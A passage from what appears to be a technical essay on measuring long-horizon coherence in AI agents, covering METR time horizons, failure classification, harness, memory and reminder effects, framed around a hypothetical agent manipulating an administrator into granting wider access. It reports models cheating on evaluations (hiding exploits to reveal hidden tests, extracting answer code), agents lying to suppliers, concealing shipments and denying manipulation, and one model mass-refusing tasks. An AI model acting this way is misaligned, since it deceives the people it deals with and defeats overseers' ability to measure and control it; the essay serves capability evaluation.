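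Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, vary task length more systematically in a diagnostic benchmark called HORIZON. They define length independently of the agent being tested, using the intrinsic horizon, *H\**, which is the smallest number of effective actions an optimal agent needs to finish the task. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website has an *H\** of 8, even if an inefficient agent takes 50 actions.

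They then lengthen tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that no agent can skip, such as additional permission checks in an operating system:

*H\**(*s*) = *H\**(base) + Δ(*s*),

where *s* is the level of extension and Δ grows with it. Breadth extension joins *s* independent tasks into one:

*H\**(*s*) = *H\**₁ + … + *H\**ₛ + ε(*s*),

where ε(*s*) is the extra work of switching between the tasks and checking that one hasn't upset another. If an agent completes the short version and fails the extended one in the same harness, the extension made the difference. A simulated year of shopkeeping can't show that.

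Wang and colleagues collected over 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Performance fell as task length increased in all four domains, but at very different points. Robot agents could collapse on tasks of only a few steps, while web agents could handle tasks of similar length. Agents don't break down at the same number of steps in every domain, so a breaking point measured with robots or databases may not apply to conversation.

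They also used a language model to label the failures with seven overlapping categories, such as false assumptions, planning errors and forgotten constraints. Planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks grew longer. On 40 runs that people also labelled, the model's labels agreed well with theirs (κ = 0.84, where κ measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect). The people agreed less well with one another (κ = 0.61), so choosing the categories takes a fair amount of judgement.

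Wang and colleagues conclude that scaling up the underlying models won't be enough and that developers need better methods for planning and memory. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they didn't add a memory module to see how many of the memory failures it would prevent.

### One model, three time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and estimates the horizon from how often it succeeds at each. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, the estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes. This figure doesn't measure how long the model ran or how many calendar days a job can span.

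The calculation assumes that evaluators can tell a success from a failure. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this proved difficult. METR (2026) detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR scored these attempts:

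| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

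Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it skipped. METR adds that the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks can affect how much a model cheats, so even the lowest figure depends partly on the test setup.

The scoring method used in a safety argument has to fit the claim being made. The standard method, which counts every forbidden shortcut as a failure, suits a claim about how much legitimate software work a model can do. But it could understate the danger of a model trying to get wider access from an administrator, because that model has no reason to follow the rules. The 270-hour figure doesn't measure this threat either, because skill at breaking into a test suite is a poor guide to skill at winning someone's trust.

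### How little of this concerns people

Almost all of these tasks involve business, software or puzzles. In a year of Vending-Bench 2, a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens, which strains context management far more than the five-week campaign against the administrator would.

The campaign is also harder because the administrator's attitude can change between messages. *Business Arena* (2026) notes that long coding benchmarks show frontier models staying coherent as they work, but that nothing in those tests changes while the agent is working.

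In Vending-Bench 2, the models' dealings with suppliers and competitors come closest to influence on people. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Futurism reports that in a competitive version of the test, Opus 4.6 steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated months later.

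A deception that an agent stores in its notes, or keeps up for months, somewhat resembles a campaign. But the suppliers and rivals in these runs were language models, most of the lies took only an email or two, and Andon scored the agents on money rather than on whether anyone kept believing their lies.

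## Sorting failures by reading the transcripts

A final score doesn't show whether an agent lost track of its plan or stopped on day six for no good reason. Someone has to read the transcript, which records what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. In March 2024, METR published guidelines for turning such readings into a score. The score should reflect what the model could do after moderate further elicitation, even if the evaluator doesn't do all of it.

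### METR's procedure

The evaluator needs two sets of tasks, a development set to practise on and a test set to keep for the end. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, Barnes, who works at METR, contrasts this kind of protocol with an ordinary benchmark, which is usually just a data set. The steps are:

1. Give the model basic elicitation. This means some training in following instructions and using tools, and the best harness available, with a way to handle tasks that outgrow the context window.
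2. Run the model on the development set and sort the causes of failure. A *spurious failure* is unrelated to the model's underlying capability, and a small, general fix removes it. A *trade-off failure* is easy to fix on one task, but the fix may do harm on others. A *real failure* has no obvious fix.
3. Fix every spurious failure, and try to reduce the other two kinds by training the model or improving the harness. Stop after treating every major type of failure, or after treating the five most important if new types keep appearing.
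4. Run the model on the test set. Wherever a spurious failure occurs, fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the mistake and continue from there, or count the run as a success.
5. Leave the real failures as failures.

METR lets evaluators either correct trade-offs on the test set, as they would spurious failures, or work on them beforehand on the development set and count any that remain as failures.

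METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", based on its experience of which failures had been easy to fix. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way and had no experiment showing that the three kinds of failure form natural groups.

METR has since tried parts of the procedure. In its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4o, trained annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of the mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and only 6 as trade-offs. The harness handled long runs by cutting out the middle of the transcript, so the model never had to summarise its own history. That may partly explain why trade-offs were so rare, since many of METR's examples involve poor summaries.

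METR also tested whether fixing one kind of mistake would make failed runs succeed. It chose ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. It rewound each run to that point, sampled new actions until one was free of the mistake, and let the agent continue. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent kept repeating an action until it ran out of tokens. So some failures are easy to fix, but fixing one often exposes another. The experiment doesn't establish that spurious failures are easier to fix than real ones, because METR didn't try to patch any real ones.

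Later, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reviewed failed runs by an earlier checkpoint. Some failures seemed genuine, while others came from ambiguous tasks or tasks that assumed tools the agent lacked. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the model's 50% time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. That increase was small compared with the original estimate's uncertainty range of 75 minutes to almost six hours. GPT-5's horizon rose by about the same proportion, so the faulty tasks hadn't distorted the comparison between the two models.

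### Sorting failures of coherence

METR wrote its lists for general autonomous work, but they apply fairly directly to a campaign against the administrator.

| What the agent does | Category | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Announces on day six that it has done enough, with most of its token budget left | Spurious | A reminder of the remaining budget, or a little training, should cure it on almost any task |
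| Writes instructions for a human colleague to carry out the rest | Spurious | It wrongly assumes that someone else is doing part of the work |
| Leaves the administrator's new manager out of its daily summary | Trade-off | Longer summaries would keep the fact but could fill the context window |
| Drops a promising approach after one polite refusal | Trade-off | An instruction to persist could also make it persist with hopeless approaches |
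| Gets absorbed in the administrator's printer trouble and never returns to the access rights | Real | It has become distracted from its goal, and no obvious fix exists |

Spurious failures can be hard to tell from trade-offs. METR counts giving up on the whole task with budget to spare as spurious, but giving up too easily on one approach as a trade-off. If an agent stopped writing to the administrator, an evaluator has to work out which of the two it did.

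The same symptom can also belong in any of the three categories, depending on its cause. Take the agent that asks on day nine about something the administrator answered on day two. If a bug in the harness deleted the answer, the failure is spurious. If the agent's own summary left it out, the failure is a trade-off. If the answer was in the context and the model didn't use it, the failure is real. The reader therefore needs to see the model's exact input on day nine, as well as the messages it sent.

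An agent that writes strange text may still be acting coherently. METR saw GPT-4o produce nonsense in some of its longer runs and still use its tools and finish the task. In other runs, the nonsense came just before a worthless answer. A campaign depends on whether the agent's actions still serve the plan, although an administrator who received the nonsense would notice it.

### Why "real" does not mean incapable

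METR calls a failure "real" when the evaluators can see no obvious fix and don't know whether more elicitation would help. According to METR, the cause may be a limit of the model or a harness that isn't sophisticated enough and would take a lot of work to improve or replace. One of its examples is the difficulty of compressing everything an agent has learned on a long task into its context window. A better memory tool could well solve that problem.

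Forgetting the goal is one failure that is hard to classify. METR lists it as a real failure. Wang and colleagues, whose HORIZON benchmark has a similar category for forgotten constraints, treat it as a weakness in the agent's design and suggest that the harness explicitly track the constraints. If a harness that restates the goal every morning stops the forgetting on most tasks, the failure was spurious, and the evaluators hadn't thought of the fix.

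A count of real failures therefore depends on who sorted them and when, because it includes only those that a particular team couldn't readily fix with the tools available at the time. These failures are the ones worth investigating further in an argument about inability, since only they might reflect one.

### Warning signs

Some patterns across runs suggest that the setup is at fault, even before anyone has assigned each failure to a category.

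**High variance between runs** can be a sign of a fault in the evaluation. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on the same task. The task may be ambiguous, the software may crash occasionally, or a lucky guess may earn a high score. Poor elicitation can also produce this pattern. If one campaign stays on course until day 29 and an identical one collapses on day two, the evaluator should read the two transcripts side by side. High variance isn't proof of a fault, though. In its evaluation protocol, METR reports that results can vary a lot between identical runs, even at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words.

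**Failure on easy tasks** is another sign. The success rate should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. Before running a 30-day campaign, an evaluator could give the agent two days to get a cooperative administrator to share his calendar. An agent that fails at this probably has a problem unrelated to the length of the campaign.

The third sign is **the same error in the same direction**. If a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, a little training or a line in the prompt may correct it. Errors in both directions reflect poor judgement, which is harder to fix. METR applies this distinction to token budgets, treating consistently giving up too early as a spurious failure and misjudging token needs in both directions as a real one. In a campaign, an agent that always writes two days too soon is easier to correct than one whose timing is erratic.

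The most thorough published example of such a check is the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. The institute examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 cybersecurity tasks. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, labelled B4, were around 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually typed into the tool for submitting answers. The model hadn't seriously attempted those tasks, so its low score doesn't show whether it could do them.

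Other models in the study may have stopped trying, which made them look as if they were losing coherence. As they went on, their messages grew longer and more rambling, and they called fewer tools. But many of these messages claimed that the task was impossible or asked the user for help, and one was a resignation addressed to "My dearest friend". Whenever a model sent a message without a tool call, the harness prompted it to continue. These prompts cluttered the context and may have made the problem worse. The institute didn't rerun the tasks with the problems fixed, so it couldn't say how many more the models would have solved. The newest models it tested hardly ever gave up in this way.

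### Twenty failed campaigns

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 simulated 30-day campaigns in which another language model plays the administrator. The administrator never widens the agent's access. After reading the transcripts, the evaluator attributes 6 failures to spurious causes, 8 to trade-offs and 6 to real causes.

| How she scores the campaigns | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As run | 0 of 20 | 0% |
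| Credit the spurious failures | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Credit the spurious failures and the trade-offs | 14 of 20 | 70% |

METR's guidelines allow either of the last two scores if the evaluator tried to fix the trade-offs on the development set before accepting them. But a developer could hardly claim that a model with a 70% success rate was unable to manipulate anyone. The evaluator should publish all three scores, along with the number of failures in each category.

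The figure that matters most depends on who would run the campaign. A human operator could repair many of the trade-offs by correcting the agent's summaries, but a misaligned model acting alone may have to proceed without those corrections.

The figures are also imprecise because there were only twenty campaigns. The 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 54% for the 30% figure and about 46% to 88% for the 70% figure. These intervals account only for chance variation and assume that she sorted every failure correctly.

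Counting a failure as a success also assumes that nothing else would have gone wrong. An agent that gave up on day six still had 24 days to contradict itself or make the administrator suspicious. If patched campaigns succeeded only 40% of the time, as METR's patched GPT-4o runs did, the 30% would become 12% and the 70% would become 28%. The 40% comes from ten short runs by an old model, and METR patched only one type of mistake, so it can't be used to estimate the true rate. The example still shows how much the credited score depends on an assumption the evaluator could test.

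In a simulation, an evaluator can fairly easily test whether the agent would have succeeded without the mistake on day six. She can rewind to that day, correct the mistake and continue. She can't do this with a human volunteer, because he remembers what the agent wrote. She would have to start again with someone new and wait another month. Evaluators running the most realistic tests will therefore be the most tempted to award credit without a rerun.

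Even the 70% isn't a ceiling. The six real failures might also yield to a better harness or further training.

### Who should do the sorting

In METR's scheme, the evaluators read every test run that scored below full marks and write down why it failed. A third party can then check the transcripts and explanations. This check matters because the people sorting the failures may want a particular result. A developer who wants to release a model gains by calling a failure real, because it then still counts as a failure in the score. METR therefore treats a significant drop in the score after the evaluators exclude or rerun some runs as a sign of gaming.

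METR expects that an attentive person who can follow complex instructions could find and correct spurious failures that come from a model's habits, without special knowledge of the task. Manipulation is harder to judge because it depends on how people come to trust one another. The transcript readers should therefore include someone who knows about fraud or persuasion, who can help decide whether the administrator's new manager was a crucial fact or a harmless omission.

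Language models can do part of the reading. The UK AI Security Institute used GPT-4.1 to look for statements such as "the task can't be solved", and paid about £30 to check 90 transcripts for each statement. The results were more reliable when the model read one message at a time rather than a whole transcript. But a coherence failure usually lies in how messages relate to each other. The question on day nine looks reasonable to a reader who hasn't seen day two. The institute recommends combining several methods, such as manual reading, searches and automated scans, and publishing the results with the evaluation. It also concluded that its own manual review had needed a tighter protocol.

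At least two people should sort the same failures independently, so that the evaluator can measure how far they agree. The usual measure is κ, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters each sort the twenty campaigns into 6 spurious failures, 8 trade-offs and 6 real failures, and agree on 15 of them. Observed agreement is 0.75. Chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.34, so κ is about 0.62. Wang and colleagues' human annotators reached a similar κ, 0.61, though with different categories.

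Both raters would report scores of 30% and 70%, even though they disagree about a quarter of the campaigns, so comparing their totals would miss the disagreement. It is better to give a range. If both raters call the same 4 campaigns spurious and at least one of them calls 8 spurious, the score with spurious failures credited lies between 20% and 40%.

Raters can also agree and both be too generous. METR acknowledges in its *Autonomy evals guide* that its method will overestimate a model's capabilities if evaluators wrongly treat real failures as spurious, and may underestimate them if evaluators treat spurious failures as real. Evaluators who reread only the failures can only find reasons to raise the score, so the process is biased upward. METR called its own review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "a highly biased procedure" for this reason. Reading the successes as well would help, since some may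 result from bugs or memorised answers, but the twenty campaigns include no successes.

For a safety argument, an inflated score is the less dangerous error, because it won't make a harmful model look safe. It can still delay a harmless product, and a developer who expects inflated scores may start to ignore them. The evaluator can limit the inflation by counting a failure as a success only if she can name the fix and has seen it work on the development set. Better still, she could rerun the six spurious campaigns with the fixes in place. If two of them then succeeded, the score would be 10% instead of 30%.

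## Changing the harness, memory, prompt and budget

An evaluator can read a transcript and guess why a long run failed. To test the guess, she keeps the model fixed, changes the harness, the memory, the prompt, or the number of tokens or attempts, and runs the task again. If the model now stays coherent, it had the ability and the first setup didn't elicit it. If it still fails, she has ruled out only one remedy, and another might still work.

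A comparison must use the same model version, tasks and scoring on both sides, and ideally change only one part of the setup. Published comparisons seldom meet all these conditions. Their results also differ. In some, the harness hardly affects the score, while in others it accounts for most of it.

### Harnesses that made little difference

In February 2026, METR checked whether its fairly plain harnesses were limiting models' performance on the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. It compared them with Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in METR's minimal ReAct loop. GPT-5 ran in Codex and in METR's Triframe. Before every action in Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals so the harness can carry out the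 best one.

METR compared the time horizons with a bootstrap, drawing many random samples from the results and recalculating the horizons for each. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what you'd expect if the two performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

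This doesn't prove that the harnesses are equally good. METR described its wrappers for the two commercial products as unpolished, and thought that prompting the agents not to give up early might improve their results moderately. People usually supervise these products as they work, but nobody did in these tests. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted, but there was no user to reply.

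*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a similar result with harnesses that differed less in design. The study ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 coding tasks. Each model's pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was clearly larger than chance would explain.

How the agents failed depended on the harness, though. In Goose, they mostly made reasoning errors. In OpenHands-SDK, they made verification errors or ran out of turns, and in OpenCode they got stuck in idle loops or ran out of time. These patterns held for both models. An evaluator who had used only OpenCode might easily have taken the idle loops as evidence that the models lose track of the task, even though the pattern came from the harness.

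### Harnesses that made a large difference

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The agent must discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports the model's results in two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

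| Reasoning effort | Score in the Standard harness | Score in the Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came at different levels of reasoning effort. At matching levels, the gap ranges from 36 to about 80 points. An evaluator who had seen only the Standard result at low effort would have badly underestimated Astra.

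OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's own. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary. OpenAI observed that the model then learned better over time and followed more coherent strategies.

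OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than its score, but ARC Prize's later test of Astra supports OpenAI's account. Neither organisation published a separate score for each change, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Retained reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gap was still 61.5 points at the "none" setting, where Astra presumably had little hidden reasoning to preserve.

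In *Just a wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked at a wider range of tasks, using existing results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In the strongest cases, changing the harness cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. After allowing for cost and for differences between benchmarks, the harness explained more of the variation in scores than the model did.

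That finding depends on which harnesses were in the data. Gundlach and colleagues compared most of them with a single general-purpose harness, and acknowledge that a weaker baseline would have made the others look better. Most of the specialised harnesses also appear on only one benchmark, which makes the effects of harness and benchmark hard to separate. And a hundredfold cost saving leaves open whether the model could have reached the same accuracy in the worse harness with more money.

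*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace preregistered his predictions and ran five models in three harnesses. The first was ReAct. In the second, the model plans, acts and rates its own progress in separate roles. In the third, the model writes a full plan and a fresh copy carries it out. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the harness with three roles. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst harness was only 6 points.

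Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but on the harder tasks Opus gained more than the smaller Claude models. ReAct had somewhat different tools from the other two, so the 28-point gap doesn't reflect the control loop alone. The figure also excludes runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface, and counting those as failures halves the gap to 14 points. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning, and a model that can reason before acting may have less need for a harness that makes it plan.

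### Why the results differ

METR compared good harnesses with each other. It had paired each model with whichever of METR's own two harnesses seemed to suit that model better, and Starace notes that METR's original work on time horizons included two to three engineer-weeks of tuning for two of the models. ARC Prize, by contrast, deliberately made its Standard harness minimal to compare models on equal terms. METR's result therefore suggests that a competent team's simple loop can match a commercial product on these tasks, but not that a model will do equally well in any harness.

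The tasks matter too. In a coding task, much of the agent's work is recorded in the files, so an agent that has forgotten what it did can make up for its poor memory by opening them and running the tests again. In an ARC game, the screen shows where everything is but not what the agent has learned about the rules. If the harness discards the reasoning the agent used to work out the rules, the agent has only its notes to rely on.

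This may also explain why the harness mattered so much in MerchantBench, where agents had to connect late refunds and bad reviews to their earlier decisions.

The five-week campaign against the administrator is probably closer to the games than to the coding tasks. The agent can't recover what he said in week one, how he reacted or what it promised him by inspecting its surroundings, unless the harness or the company's message history preserves the past messages. An evaluator testing manipulation therefore can't cite METR's result as a reason to skip the comparison. None of these studies measured persuasion, so she would have to test how much the harness matters there.

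### How large the token budget should be

An agent that runs out of tokens fails whether or not it was still coherent. METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 16 million, and told the agents how much they had left. It then plotted what each agent's score would have been at every smaller budget, counting any run that hadn't finished within that budget as a failure. If the line flattens well before the limit, more tokens would probably raise the score very little.

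The plot of successes against tokens spent didn't clearly flatten for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, which was a good reason to suspect that the token budget might be limiting the result. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens and the time horizon barely changed, so the smaller budget had made little difference. Evaluators can make the same plot for campaigns, though they should also check whether agents rush to finish as they near the limit.

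A budget that is ample in one harness may be far too small in another. Vats and Golev found that harnesses with similar pass rates differed by up to 40-fold in the tokens used per solved task. Suppose one harness typically needs 50,000 tokens for a task and another needs 2 million. With a cap of 1 million, the second would fail almost every time, and the same model would look incapable. To argue that a model is unable to do a task, evaluators should give each harness as large a budget as the relevant operator could afford, rather than giving both the same budget.

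Spending more doesn't always make up for a bad harness. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's runs cost about $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness and about $17,000 to $23,000 in the Provider Adapter, yet the Standard runs scored much lower at every level of effort. Much of the extra money probably went to working out the same rules again.

### What memory tools, summaries, plans and reminders do

These devices address different failures, and each can cause new ones.

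| Device | What it does | Failure it addresses | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Replaces a long history with a short account of it | The history outgrows the context window or clutters it | The summary omits the administrator's new manager, or gets a fact wrong |
| Memory tool | Stores facts or whole messages for the agent to look up | The agent needs an exact detail that is no longer in its context | The agent never looks, or finds an outdated entry |
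| Plan file | Keeps the goal, the remaining steps and their dates in one place | The agent drifts or skips a step | The agent follows the plan after it has stopped making sense |
| Reminder | Repeats the goal, a commitment or the remaining budget at set times | The agent gets distracted or stops early | The agent reads it and continues as before |

Summaries are now routine in long runs. The agent pauses, a language model summarises the conversation so far, and the agent continues with the summary in place of the original (*Slipstream*, 2026). Harnesses often do this well before the context window is full, because models can get worse as it fills up. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the agent can't detect an error from the summary alone, such as a statement that the administrator agreed to something he had only promised to think about.

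A memory tool can let the agent check its earlier history. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Forget Freely, Grep Later* with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose context window they limited to 32,768 tokens. In one setup, the harness summarised the history whenever it got too long. In the other, it also saved every message and tool result to a text file that the model could search by keyword. They later trained the model separately for each setup, but the results from before training are a fair test of the harness because the weights were identical.

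On a task that required exact values from a long stream of records, the untrained model scored 10.9% with summaries alone and 93.9% with the searchable file. On finding and counting entries in service logs, it scored 6.6% and 75.0%. The difference was only about 4 points on questions about what had happened in another agent's run, many of which concerned causes or changes that a summary can preserve. When the model had to research three questions at once, it did slightly better with summaries alone, 45.2% against 40.9%, but after training it did better with the file.

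A campaign needs both kinds of memory. A summary may be enough for the agent to know that the administrator is growing friendlier. But to avoid contradicting itself, the agent may need to know exactly what it told him about its deadline, which a summary is much more likely to omit. So if an agent mostly fails by getting small facts wrong, the evaluator should try a searchable record before concluding anything about the model.

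An agent may not use a tool it has been given. *CTXAgent* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, open-weight models with a tool for condensing their context didn't notice without prompting when the context had deteriorated. The researchers had to add checks at fixed intervals and a forced fallback. Stronger models may need less of this help, but an evaluator should still count how often the agent reads its memory before reporting that memory made no difference.

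*Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) combined condensing the context with selective recall. The agents consistently used less context, but whether they performed better depended on the model and the task. A memory system that reduces context use therefore may not restore coherence.

These studies tested plan files less directly. METR noticed a drawback when Opus 4.5 worked in Claude Code, which encourages to-do lists. In one run, the model wrote a four-step plan, realised only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suspected the model was reluctant to untick items it had already completed. In a campaign, an agent like this might send a request scheduled for day 20 even though the administrator had become suspicious on day 19.

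Starace's results are more encouraging about structured planning. On the harder GAIA tasks, 38% of the ReAct runs in which a tool returned an error still ended with a correct answer, compared with 57% in the harness with three roles and 51% in the one that planned first. Recovering from a failed web search is much simpler than recovering from a wary administrator's refusal, but both require the agent to return to its goal after a setback.

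Reminders seem to work best when the agent has neglected something it still knows. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes real vending machines in offices, where agents readily gave in to customers' requests. One Claude Sonnet 4 agent introduced a happy hour and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, it asked Andon for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. In Andon's experience, reminding an agent of its profit goal helped keep it on track. But Andon had no comparison group, and these reminders came from people who had noticed a problem, so an automatic reminder every morning might help less.

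Reminders work much less well when the problem is already in the context. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) examined cases in which a user had pressured a model into a wrong answer. Asking the model to reset restored the right answer in 2 of 14 cases, and asking it to verify its own answer did so in 3. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11, and starting with a fresh context worked in all 14. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to matter for a test. If a campaign goes wrong because of an early misunderstanding, removing the misunderstanding from the agent's context is much more effective than telling the agent to think again.

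### Restating the task during a conversation

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) contains the best-known controlled test of a remedy for lost coherence. Laban and Hayashi took tasks that models could do from a single instruction and split each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how quickly they melt. Average performance fell by 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task.

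Splitting the instructions hadn't lost important information, since the models scored about 95% as well as with the original when they received all the pieces at once as a list. Length wasn't the main difficulty either, because two models that Laban and Hayashi tested further got lost in conversations of only two turns. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose an answer too early, and keep relying on it even after the user said something that didn't fit.

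Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times, which let them distinguish a model's best performance from its consistency. They defined aptitude as the 90th-percentile score and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% on average but more than doubled unreliability. Most of the models could still do most of the tasks on a good run, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have mistaken their lower reliability for lower ability.

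Two remedies were tried on two models. *Recap* adds a final turn that restates everything the user has said, while *Snowball* restates everything the user has said so far at every turn.

| How the model gets the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, all at once | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| Pieces in one list | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| One piece per turn | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| One piece per turn, with a recap at the end | 76.6% | 66.5% |
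| One piece per turn, restating earlier pieces each time | 65.3% | 61.8% |

For GPT-4o, the final recap recovered about half of the loss and the repeated reminders about a fifth. The recap has an unfair advantage because it gives the model an extra attempt at the answer. It is also unrealistic in ordinary use, since nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last. In a campaign, the harness could add a recap before every message, but that would be closer to the repeated reminders, which helped GPT-4o less.

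Even with the recap, the models fell well short of their original scores, perhaps because their own mistaken answers were still in the context. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested this possibility with newer models. In its method, a second copy of the model, or another model, works out a description of the task from the user's messages alone. The harness then checks the assistant's work against that description and, if something is wrong, replaces the conversation with a rebuilt version. On coding tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from 15.8% to 64.4%.

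The researchers selected the tasks for difficulty and regenerated only the last turn of a conversation that had already gone wrong. The result therefore measures recovery from a known problem, and the gain over whole conversations could be smaller. Ordinary summaries of the full conversation didn't produce the same improvement, even with more computation. Telling the model that described the task to ignore the assistant's messages didn't help enough either, and the messages had to be hidden from it. This fits the results on resetting, since a summary helps only if it leaves out the mistake.

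Deleting the assistant's messages can also destroy information the agent needs. In a customer-service tool-use test, deleting these messages reduced every model's score to zero because the results of the tool calls were recorded only there. The rebuilding method avoided that collapse but did no better than leaving the conversation alone. The same problem applies to a manipulation campaign, because the agent's promises, excuses and invented background are in its own messages. A harness that deletes them to clear up a misunderstanding may cause the contradictions the evaluator wanted to prevent.

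### When the model and the tools change together

People often take Project Vend, a shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs set up in Anthropic's San Francisco office, as a sign of how quickly agents are improving. In the first phase, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the shop. According to Willison's post *Project Vend*, it had a notes tool and web search, and could talk to customers over Slack. It lost money, sold tungsten cubes well below cost and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

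The second phase went much better, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lists many changes. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. The agent received new instructions, a customer database, a browser, a tool for setting reminders and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager and a third to handle merchandise. It kept adjusting the setup throughout, so there was no clean break between the phases. The staff who bought from the agent also gradually tired of pressing for discounts.

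Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before replying to a request. That is plausible, and if so, a prompt and some research tools fixed much of what looked like poor judgement. The manager probably helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. Anthropic wrote that the shop may have started making money in spite of the manager.

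This record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models. That would have required running the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones. Without the first run, the original shop's failures are weak evidence of what Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have done. Anthropic wanted the shop to work, so it had little need to separate the effect of the models from that of the tools, but an evaluator making a claim about a model does need to.

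### Testing two changes together

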